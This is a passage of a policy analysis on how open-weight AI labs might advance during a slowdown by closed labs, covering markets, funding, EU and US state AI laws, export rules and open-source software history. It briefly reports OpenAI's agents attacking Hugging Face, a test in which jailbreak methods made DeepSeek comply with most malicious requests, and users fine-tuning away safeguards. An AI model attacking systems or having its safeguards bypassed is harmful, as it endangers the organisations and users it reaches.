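The institute admits that few models are suitable. They have to beat Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not give away the labs' secrets. The plan has a more basic weakness as a way to continue progress during a slowdown, because a lab that stopped training better models would soon have nothing new to release, and the models it did release would deliberately be worse than its best ones.

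Depending on how Congress wrote the law, the plan might make it easier for closed labs to agree on a slower pace by giving them legal room to cooperate on safety. But the weights they released in exchange would give everyone else a better base model to build on.

Lambert also suggests that open developers stop chasing the frontier and build small, cheap models for specific repetitive tasks, which closed agents could use as tools. This might well be the better business, but it would leave nobody to replace the closed labs if they slowed down.

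### Where customers and capital would go

If closed labs stopped training new models but kept selling the old ones, their customers would have no immediate reason to leave. They would move gradually as open models caught up, mostly to save money. Mozilla found that in September the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the price. In its survey, developers put open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and blamed poorer tools more than weaker models. Closed labs would therefore keep some customers just because their tools are better.

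Customers would move to open models much faster if access to closed ones were restricted. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, as the Manhattan Institute recounts.

Open labs might not be able to serve everyone who switched to them. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing capacity, according to Financial Express' *Kimi K3 boom puts Moonshot AI on track for $50 billion IPO*. Other companies can host open models, which helps, but they need chips too. Closed labs could supply some. SpaceX, which develops the closed Grok models, already rents part of its data centre to Reflection, and a closed lab with idle hardware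 would have a good reason to do the same.

Whether investors would fund open models is harder to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Even a small part of that money would transform a company like Reflection. But investors paid for a share in businesses that could charge high prices for something scarce. Lambert says open models overtaking closed ones could be an "economically catastrophic success", with profits and revenue collapsing across the industry. Investors who expected that would put their money outside AI.

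Kimi K3's launch is some evidence that money can move towards open labs while the rest of the sector suffers. Technology shares fell, while Moonshot's valuation rose from $31.5 billion to $50 billion within about three months. But investors were responding to a very good model, and they might be much less eager if governments began to restrict AI. DeepSeek's second funding round is also inconclusive. Its investors were named just before the S&P 500 fell into a correction on 20 November, but they had agreed to invest weeks earlier. Axios is also careful about predicting trouble for the closed labs, because it suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek might ruin their backers, and both labs' revenues have risen enormously since.

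For a slowdown of a year or two, new capital may not matter much. DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $23 billion. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and DeepSeek could sustain that spending for more than four years, ignoring its other costs. It would more likely struggle to get enough good chips.

If closed labs bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have even more reason to create other customers and less reason to worry about competing with those labs, but it would also have less money to spend. Since it has already committed to the computing capacity, the stronger motive would probably matter more at first and the lost revenue later. State investors would be the least likely to stop funding open models, especially in China, where a pause by American companies would look like an opportunity.

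A restriction on closed labs would probably bring open labs more customers than they could serve and enough money to continue for a few years. A general collapse in AI investment would hurt open labs too, but the best-funded ones could survive it for longer than any slowdown companies have proposed would last.

### Whether a leading lab would stay open

Lambert sees only a small chance that open models will ever be the best available. He thinks it would take a breakthrough that the closed labs somehow failed to learn about, or a general halt in progress. A slowdown that applied only to closed labs would make this outcome much more likely, because open labs could keep advancing. The leading lab would then have to decide whether to publish its weights.

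Releasing a model pays for itself if

B > h × R

Here R is the revenue the lab would earn by keeping the model closed, h is the share of R it would lose to other hosts by releasing the weights, and B is the value of the users, recruits and investors the release attracts. If a follower could earn $1 billion from a closed model and would lose 30% of that to other hosts, openness would cost it $300 million, which may be worth it for the attention. If taking the lead raised the possible revenue to $10 billion, the cost would be $3 billion, and a lab that already had the world's best model would need less help attracting attention. Releasing the weights would also help its rivals catch up.

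The formula fits companies that sell access to models. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it loses much less revenue by releasing a model. Alibaba falls somewhere between Nvidia and the companies that sell access.

No open lab has clearly led, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do if it did. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, when the Artificial Analysis index ranked it third in the world. That is encouraging for supporters of openness, but Moonshot had promised the release in advance and required large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Other companies, such as Meta, Mistral and MiniMax, have closed models or tightened licences, which shows that a policy of openness can change. They weren't leading at the time, however, so their decisions aren't evidence that taking the lead causes the change.

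A lab could also compromise by waiting before releasing its weights. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before it published the weights, and a leading lab could similarly sell a model exclusively for several months first. Its open models would then be slightly behind its closed models at the frontier.

DeepSeek seems the most likely to publish a leading model promptly, because Liang controls the company and says he cares more about the technology than about making money. Moonshot and Reflection will have to answer to investors who paid for growth. Most of these labs would probably still release their weights if they led by only a few weeks, since such a short lead would be worth little. If they led by six months, they would more likely than not delay the release or restrict the licence, and Beijing or Washington might make that decision for them.

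## How AI laws and export rules treat open weights

The main European and American AI laws require tests, documentation and incident reports, but they don't limit how fast a company may build better models. Their heaviest duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Open labs avoid these duties mostly because their models used less compute than that, and only occasionally because the weights are open. An open lab that caught up with a stalled frontier would lose most of its exemption in Europe, but might keep it in the American states.

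### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts systems with free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve practices banned by Article 5, or fall under Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. This exemption helps people who build products, but the rules on models matter more for a lab like DeepSeek.

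Since August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the EU. In the current text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, paragraph 2 exempts open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from the representative requirement. The last two duties still apply. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or show that the developer respected copyright. The exemption therefore saves some paperwork, but not much for a lab that already publishes detailed technical reports.

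The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The developer must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. According to the recital, a model's openness is not a good enough reason to waive these duties.

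The duty to prevent theft makes sense while an open-weight model is being trained, but it serves little purpose after release, when anyone can download the weights.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A lab that trails the frontier by six months has a reasonable case, though the Commission can reject it. If closed labs stopped and an open lab caught up with them, this argument would fail, and the Commission could designate the open lab's model even if its training compute was below the threshold. The open lab would then have the same obligations in Europe as any other leading developer. These would add work before each release, but closed labs have continued training under the same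 rules.

### What the Commission accepts as open

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who can claim the exemption. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission (2025) rules out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, cap the number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. A developer may forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate, and may sell optional support or premium versions.

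Several well-known open-weight models would fail this test. Moonshot requires large businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which easily passes.

Tencent's earlier licences excluded users in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds its model into a product sold there, the company selling the product is responsible rather than the developer. A foreign lab could probably use such a clause to avoid most of its European duties even while its weights remained publicly available online.

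Companies that modify an open model take on duties of their own only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Few of the 151,000 models derived from Qwen can have come close to that, but Cursor passed it with Composer 2.5, if its own figures are right. The guidelines also count the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from. Composer 2.5's base, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and accounts for 15% of the total, so

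5.8 × 10²⁴ / 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Starting from somebody else's open model therefore doesn't keep a company below the line.

Distillation might let a lab learn from a model trained with ten times the threshold compute and still stay under the threshold, unless the Commission designated the resulting model. The developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the teacher model. It does have to count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but this adds very little. Lambert's high estimate is that three Chinese labs took 400 billion tokens of text from Claude. If we assume the teacher used 100 billion active parameters, generating that text took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold.

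### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

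Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose the results of their risk assessments.

Open release changes very little about how the law applies. The law's definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Its requirement to describe security practices covers only unreleased weights, which suggests that legislators expected some companies to release theirs. One kind of reportable incident, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, could hardly arise with a model that everyone may download.

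The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to slowing development. If a large developer promised to stop training at a certain level of danger and then kept training, it could break the law. An open lab below the threshold makes no promise that California can enforce. The difference is small in practice because a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause by February 2026.

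California's legislature deliberately left some developers out of its law, citing in the findings the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions.

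New York first tried to cover followers more directly. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer had spent over $100 million training frontier models. The legislature has since repealed that text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, gives the new thresholds as 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, the same as California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

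According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company is not a frontier developer under New York's requirements if it only hosts other people's models or builds applications on them. When the model is Chinese, the host may be the only company involved that New York could easily take to court.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same revenue threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first of these laws to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For comparison, Reflection's computing contract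 with SpaceX costs $5 million a day at its full rate.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. That would include any frontier developer, foreign or American, that posts its weights on the internet. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be much harder.

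### Where the open models fall

The table compares the thresholds with estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and the six-times rule. The estimates in the four rows marked "assumed tokens" could be wrong by a factor of two. GPT-5 and Grok 4 are closed models, included for comparison.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Basis | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
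| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | rule, pretraining only | probably not | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely | probably not | no |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | rule, assumed tokens | probably not | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely | probably not | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | rule, assumed tokens | uncertain | no |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | rule, assumed tokens | probably | no |
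| Kimi K3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | rule, assumed tokens | probably | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | rule, Meta's token count | yes | no |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative | yes | probably not |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative | yes | probably |

Beam may be closer to the European threshold than its pretraining compute suggests, because the guidelines also count compute used for reinforcement learning. That stage took about 1.7 times as many chip-hours as pretraining. If the chips did as much useful arithmetic per hour in both stages, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They probably did less during reinforcement learning, so Beam is most likely below the threshold.

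Kimi K3 has probably passed the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. If so, Moonshot can't use the Act's open-source exemption, whatever the model's licence allows, unless the Commission accepts that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Llama 3.1-405B is well over the threshold, but Meta released it before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

None of the open models comes near the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At Beam's efficiency and $5 per chip-hour, a lab could spend about $620 million on a single pretraining run before reaching it. The lab could match GPT-5's estimated compute without counting as a frontier developer in California.

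Some open labs, such as Meta and Alibaba, already meet the revenue test, with revenues far above $500 million. Moonshot's 2026 sales could come to roughly $500 million if its recurring revenue rose steadily between April and October. All of them remain outside the state laws because their models fall below the compute threshold, which closed labs' largest models probably exceed. During a slowdown, the laws would therefore apply only to the companies that had slowed down, until one of the labs following them trained a model several times larger than Kimi K3.

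These compute thresholds are also a poor guide to capability, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. As training methods improve, an open lab can build more capable models while staying below a fixed threshold. The EU can respond by designating individual models or changing the threshold, while California's legislature would have to amend its law.

### Export rules

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations exclude almost all published technology and software. Material counts as published when its owner has made it available to the public without restricting how it spreads, for example on a website open to everyone. A company therefore needs no licence to put a model's weights on Hugging Face, even though people in every country can then download them. Sending unpublished weights to a customer abroad is an export, which the department can control.

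The department has made exceptions before, for some encryption software and files used to 3D-print guns. It could presumably make one for weights too, but it hasn't so far.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department introduced its first export control on model weights as part of a larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The new category, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with an exception for firms based in the United States and some close allies. The control did not apply to published weights or to any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

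Under the second exclusion, the control would have stopped applying to weaker closed models each time an open lab released a stronger model, because a foreign buyer could download something better for free. If open models had caught up with the frontier, the control would not have covered any models.

The rule never came into full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department promised a replacement but announced no new control on weights. The same day, it warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips or rented computing if it knew someone would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

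Since then, the restrictions that affect open labs most have been on hardware. Limits on selling chips to China, and more recently on renting them to Chinese companies, apply whether or not a lab publishes its weights. They come closer to slowing development than anything in the AI laws, because they reduce how much a lab can train. But they cover only Chinese labs, so Reflection, Nvidia and Meta can buy as many chips as they can afford.

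Most leading open labs are primarily subject to Chinese law. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. The rules mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on the particular dangers of very capable models. A slowdown agreed by the US or the EU would not bind these labs unless China joined it.

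### The disputes of 2026

No American law dealt specifically with open weights when Microsoft organised its open letter in July, so the companies that signed were trying to prevent new rules. Anthropic did not sign, although Axios reported that Amodei said he did not support a ban on open-weight models.

Anthropic has focused instead on outlawing industrial-scale distillation and stopping the evasion of chip controls. Both measures would mainly affect today's open labs, although neither explicitly covers weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. An American law against distillation would be hard to enforce in Beijing, but Congress might have more success targeting the American companies that host the resulting models.

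Testing caused another argument in August, when a press report said that Chinese open models would escape White House testing. Government evaluators can test published weights without the developer's permission, and both CAISI and Britain's AISI examined GLM-5.2. But unless the developer cooperates, evaluators get the model at the same time as everyone else, which is too late to prevent a dangerous release.

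The proposals for pacing deal much more with large companies than with openness. As described, Amodei's September plan would cover an American open-weight lab at the frontier but not one that was still behind. It would cover a Chinese open-weight lab only if coordination with authoritarian governments succeeded.

His November proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days could have a wider effect, depending on how Congress defined a "significantly more powerful" model. If the law compared each model with the company's own previous one, Reflection would have to wait after every big improvement. If it compared each model with the best in the world, a lab that was behind could use its new models immediately until it took the lead. The second version would let open labs catch up during a slowdown and then hold them to the same pace as other labs, at least in countries that adopted the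 law.

A waiting period would also be difficult to apply to published weights. Even if the developer kept its promise not to use a new model for AI research for 90 days, anyone who downloaded the model could use it for that purpose immediately. The law would have to delay the release as well for the wait to be effective.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can tighten the filters, cut off a customer or turn the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copied the weights. Users can run the model unobserved and train away its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for another purpose.

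Regulators have limited control over a model once people have downloaded its weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to recall a model from the market and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could remove the files from Hugging Face and stop European companies from selling access, but it could not delete the copies on private machines. Licence terms don't do much to prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

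Supporters of covering open weights conclude that the law has to apply before release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer could fully publish a model's weights only after showing that the risks were manageable. They would judge each model by its capabilities and the evidence of its safety, so small models could remain open.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Regulators who demanded proof of safety might therefore block every strong open model. If they demanded only that the developer find no clear danger, they would let through some models with dangers nobody had thought to test for.

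In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and economic growth and that publishing weights already makes a developer more transparent. Open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse July's attack. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

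Supporters of exemption also argue that a country acting alone would mostly hurt its own developers. The Manhattan Institute cites a Hugging Face count in which Chinese open models received 41% of the site's downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. If American law made open release harder, many users would download more Chinese models, which the institute considers less safe. In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common methods to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is a good argument against a rule that covers only American labs, but the test also shows how weak the safeguards are in models people already download.

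A related argument is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Since anyone could already download those open models, releasing gpt-oss probably added only a little danger, although OpenAI's researchers concluded that it could add some.

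This argument works well only while open labs trail the frontier, because customers of closed labs can then already do most of what a new open model can do, although under supervision. If closed labs stopped and an open lab passed them, its next release would give the public abilities that nobody had offered before, and nobody could withdraw them. The case for restricting releases would then be strongest, but such a rule would control only publication. A lab that the law stopped from releasing its weights could still become a closed lab by training the next model and using it privately.

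## What open-source software history shows

Open-source software has a mixed record of replacing proprietary products, though people who expect open models to overtake closed ones often cite the expensive products it has replaced. Linux runs all of the world's fastest supercomputers, but open programs for image editing and office work still trail proprietary ones. In the case most like an AI slowdown, Microsoft stopped improving its web browser for about five years, and an open rival took roughly a quarter of the market.

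### Why open projects might win or stall

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) makes the best-known case for open development. Eric Raymond, a programmer, had believed that only a small, isolated team could build something as complex as an operating system, much as a few craftsmen build a cathedral. Linux, a free operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991, changed his mind. Torvalds released new versions early and often and accepted work from almost anyone, a process Raymond compared to a bazaar. Raymond's central claim is that if enough people run and read the code, somebody will notice each bug and somebody else will see how to fix it. These people barely need to coordinate, so adding more of them helps.

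In August 1998, Microsoft engineer Vinod Valloppillil wrote a confidential memo about the threat from open-source software. Eric Raymond obtained it and published it at Halloween. *Halloween Document I* (1998), as the memo became known, concedes that open projects can match commercial quality, but argues that they work best with a known target. Without a manager, thousands of strangers can follow the instruction "recreate Unix" much more easily than "make a good operating system". The memo calls pursuing a known target "chasing tail lights" and predicts that once a project has caught up, it will need massive management to go further.

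Raymond calls this nonsense in his notes on the memo, arguing that one person with a good idea can start something new and users will decide whether they like it. But the memo quotes his own view that a crowd would find it very hard to start a program from nothing, though it can test and improve one.

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, explain why programmers might work for free. They may need a program themselves, and fixing it may be the quickest way to get a working version. Good public work can also lead to a better job, start-up funding or the respect of other programmers. These later rewards are largest when many experts can see the work and judge how hard it was. Spiegel describes a study by Hann and colleagues that gives some evidence for this. Making more contributions to Apache projects didn't raise programmers' wages, but reaching a higher rank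 in the Apache community was associated with wages 13 to 27% higher.

The theory predicts that open projects will do well at tools for programmers and badly at manuals and easy interfaces for everyone else. Lerner and Tirole also predict that a company will be most tempted to open its code when it is too small to compete or is about to lose to the leader, provided it can earn more from a related product. A leading company has much less reason to do so.

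### Web servers, Linux and machine-learning frameworks

Apache, a program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers, is the clearest early success. In 1994 most American web servers ran software from a centre at the University of Illinois, which gave away the source code. Then several of the centre's programmers left to start the browser company Netscape, and the university began negotiating commercial licences. Users who sent in improvements found it hard to get a response. Brian Behlendorf, who ran *Wired* magazine's website, and six others began collecting the improvements themselves. In August 1995 they released a substantially redesigned version.

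Lerner and Tirole report that Apache ran on 31% of publicly visible web servers by April 1996, 44% by June 1997 and 55% by September 1999. A survey that included servers behind company firewalls put the 1996 share of all open-source servers at only 7%. Apache still replaced a faltering leader within a year or two, and it could do so that quickly because the leader had already published its source code. An open lab trying to replace a stalled closed lab would not have the weights of GPT or Claude to start from.

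Linux took longer. It followed the design of Unix, which universities had taught and modified for years, and displaced the expensive versions of Unix that companies such as Sun sold. By November 2017 it ran all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. In 2019 a Microsoft developer said customers were using Linux more than Windows on the company's cloud. The Halloween memo was right that Linux threatened Microsoft in servers but not on the desktop. Its prediction that progress would become so difficult after Linux caught up was wrong.

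Volunteers were only partly responsible for Linux's success. IBM committed about $1 billion to Linux in 2001, and companies have long employed most of its main developers. These companies could cooperate because none of them had to make money from the operating system itself.

Machine-learning frameworks, the software libraries researchers use to build and train models, are an even weaker example of open software beating a proprietary leader. University groups wrote early open frameworks such as Theano and Caffe. Google's DistBelief was private, but the company released its successor, TensorFlow, as open source in November 2015. Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard framework in 2020. Closed labs now build their models with open software largely because rich companies chose to give it away.

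### Hadoop and the published design

Hadoop's developers had Google's example to follow. By 2003 Google was using a system called MapReduce to process huge amounts of data on thousands of ordinary computers. To count the words in a billion web pages, for example, each computer counts the words in its share of the pages (the map step). The system then sends all the counts for a given word to the same computer, which adds them up (the reduce step). If a machine fails, another repeats its part of the work.

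Google published the design of MapReduce, but not the code, in December 2004. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building an open search engine, had their own version working the following year. Yahoo hired Cutting, and Hadoop became a separate project in February 2006, 14 months after Google's paper.

Matching Google's performance took longer. In July 2008, Yahoo used Hadoop to sort a terabyte of data in 209 seconds on 910 computers, a record for a public competition. That November, Google reported sorting the same amount in 68 seconds on 1,000 computers. Four years after the paper, and with a large company paying for the work, the open version was still about three times slower.

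Open developers moved on from the design they had copied. In 2009, researchers at Berkeley began Spark, which makes repeated calculations much faster by keeping data in memory between steps instead of writing it to disk each time. Spark largely replaced Hadoop's version of MapReduce, but Google had also been building successors to its original MapReduce, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Spark had overtaken Google's internal systems.

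### Image editing and office software

Two Berkeley students released the first public version of the image editor GIMP in 1996. Adobe's Photoshop gained adjustment layers that year, which let users change an image's colours without permanently altering the original. GIMP added a comparable feature, filters that users can revise after applying them, in version 3.0, released in March 2025, more than 28 years later. GIMP's developers could have copied Photoshop throughout that time, so having a leader to copy is clearly not enough to ensure that an open-source project keeps up.

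Microsoft Office still dominates, even though open-source office software started with corporate money behind it. Sun bought the German office suite StarOffice in 1999 and published its code the next year as OpenOffice.org, and volunteers started LibreOffice from that code in 2010.

Both cases fit Lerner and Tirole's prediction, because the typical user of a spreadsheet or a photo editor can't fix the code. But there are explanations besides quality. People have to exchange files with colleagues who use Microsoft Office or Photoshop, and even small conversion errors are annoying. Adobe and Microsoft also kept improving their products, which made it harder for the open projects to catch up.

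### Internet Explorer's five-year pause

Netscape released the source code of its browser in 1998, when the browser was losing to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Lerner and Tirole found that the project, called Mozilla, had received only about two dozen contributions from outside developers by early 2000. They guess that few outsiders contributed because Netscape had already done much of the interesting work, and because programmers didn't trust a company to run the project in the community's interest.

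After releasing Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, Microsoft maintained the browser but did little to advance it. It had about 95% of the market and little reason to hurry with the next version. The Register's *Firefox at 5* (2009) reports that Microsoft disbanded the browser team after the release, while a timeline from Mozilla dates this to May 2003. *What have you guys been doing since IE6?*, a post by the browser's manager at Microsoft, describes a more gradual dispersal. Many engineers moved to other parts of Windows, some left for Office or Xbox, and others continued to fix security holes and make hundreds of special changes for corporate customers.

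Microsoft didn't release Internet Explorer 7 until October 2006. Schwartz (2008), in *Ballmer Acknowledges Mistakes, Offers Insights on Roadmap at MIX08*, quotes the company's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, calling this "a painfully long gap".

The pause in Internet Explorer's development wasn't enough to win Mozilla many users. Rapoza (2007), in *Ross*, recalls that Mozilla 1.0 won good reviews in 2002 but barely affected Internet Explorer's 96% share. Mozilla was a bulky package of browser, email and other tools, designed largely for developers. A small group within the project had begun a simple standalone browser in April 2002, and released it as Firefox 1.0 on 9 November 2004, more than three years after Internet Explorer 6.

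This time people switched to Firefox. Datamation's *What do James Bond, the Roman Empire and Netscape have in common?* reports over 25 million downloads in the first 100 days and a share of nearly 6% in the United States by February 2005. Around the browser's first anniversary, InternetNews' *Happy Birthday, Firefox 1.0* put its share at 11.5% and Internet Explorer's at 85%. By November 2009, The Register put them at nearly 25% and nearly 65%. These figures come from different counters, but they clearly show Firefox gaining share and Internet Explorer losing it.

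Firefox probably owed most of its opportunity to Microsoft's pause in releasing new versions of Internet Explorer. In the 1990s, Microsoft had released a major version at least about every two years. At that pace, Firefox 1.0 would have faced Internet Explorer 7 and perhaps soon its successor. Microsoft could also have matched the features Firefox depended on. The best known was tabs, which let users keep several pages open in one window. In a 2006 interview with Slashdot, Microsoft's browser chief, Dean Hachamovitch, pointed out that NetCaptor, a browser built on Internet Explorer, had tabs first.

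When Microsoft resumed developing Internet Explorer, it followed Firefox. The competition inspired much of Internet Explorer 7, according to Creative Bloq's *Dean Hachamovitch*, and Hachamovitch said he had studied other browsers while developing it. Bill Gates admitted in 2006 that Microsoft had "waited too long", according to CRN's *Gates Offers Mea Culpa For Internet Explorer Development Lag*. Microsoft's return didn't reverse Firefox's gains. Firefox's share roughly doubled between November 2005 and November 2009, even though Internet Explorer 7 was on the market for about three of those four years.

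### Google's money

Firefox broke through without Google's money. Netscape and its parent, AOL, supported the project for five years before Netscape gave $2 million to start the independent Mozilla Foundation in July 2003. Baker (2007) writes in *The Mozilla Foundation Achieving Sustainability* that the foundation began with about ten employees, only two of whom worked on the code that interprets and displays web pages. Its revenue was $2.4 million in 2003 and $5.8 million in 2004. After Firefox became popular, search companies paid for the visitors that its search box sent them, and revenue rose to $52.9 million in 2005.

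At first Mozilla earned much more than it could use, and it spent only about $8.2 million in 2005. In 2006 it had revenue of $66.8 million, spent $19.8 million and was paying about 90 people (Baker, 2007, *Beyond Sustainability*). Google supplied more than 85% of that year's revenue, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2006 Financial FAQ*.

The money turned a small project into a professional one without driving the volunteers away. More than 1,000 people contributed code to Firefox 2, and Mozilla employed only about 50 of them. LWN's *A Mozilla year-end report* (2008) quotes Baker's estimate that outsiders still wrote about 40% of the code in Firefox, so a much smaller group of employees must have written the other 60%.

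Over a longer period, Firefox depended on Google for most of its funding. Fortune (2024) reports that Google provided $510 million of the $593 million in revenue in Mozilla's 2021–2022 accounts. Mozilla's finance chief testified in the American antitrust case over Google's search business that losing such payments might force Mozilla to cut back work on its browser engine, according to PPC Land's *Mozilla CFO testifies in Google search case warns of browser ecosystem risks*.

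Google had also become Firefox's main competitor. Its Chrome browser, launched in 2008, overtook Firefox within about three years. By October 2026, Firefox had about 2.6% of the market. Chrome is built mostly from open code, but Google directs its development and pays most of its developers. Firefox, an open project, had filled the gap that Microsoft left, and then a richer company took the lead.

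The timing also matters for a comparison with AI. The open-source developers already had a large body of code when Microsoft paused, but they still needed 38 months to produce a browser that people wanted. If Microsoft had paused for only one or two years, it would have resumed work before Firefox 1.0 appeared.

### Open versions of GPT-3 and AlphaFold

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met online, set out to build an open equivalent. The cloud company CoreWeave lent them chips, and in February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it scored 33.6%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

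BLOOM matched GPT-3's size. More than 1,000 researchers joined the project, which Hugging Face coordinated, and a French public supercomputer provided computing time worth about €3 million. The team trained a model with 176 billion parameters on 366 billion tokens. The six-times rule gives

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

BLOOM, released in July 2022, took about a quarter more computation to train than GPT-3. Yet it generally did worse on English tests, partly because its training was split among 46 human languages. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so BLOOM was even further behind the version customers were using. Meta's OPT-175B had come closer to the original GPT-3 two months earlier, but Meta gave the full weights only to researchers whose applications it approved.

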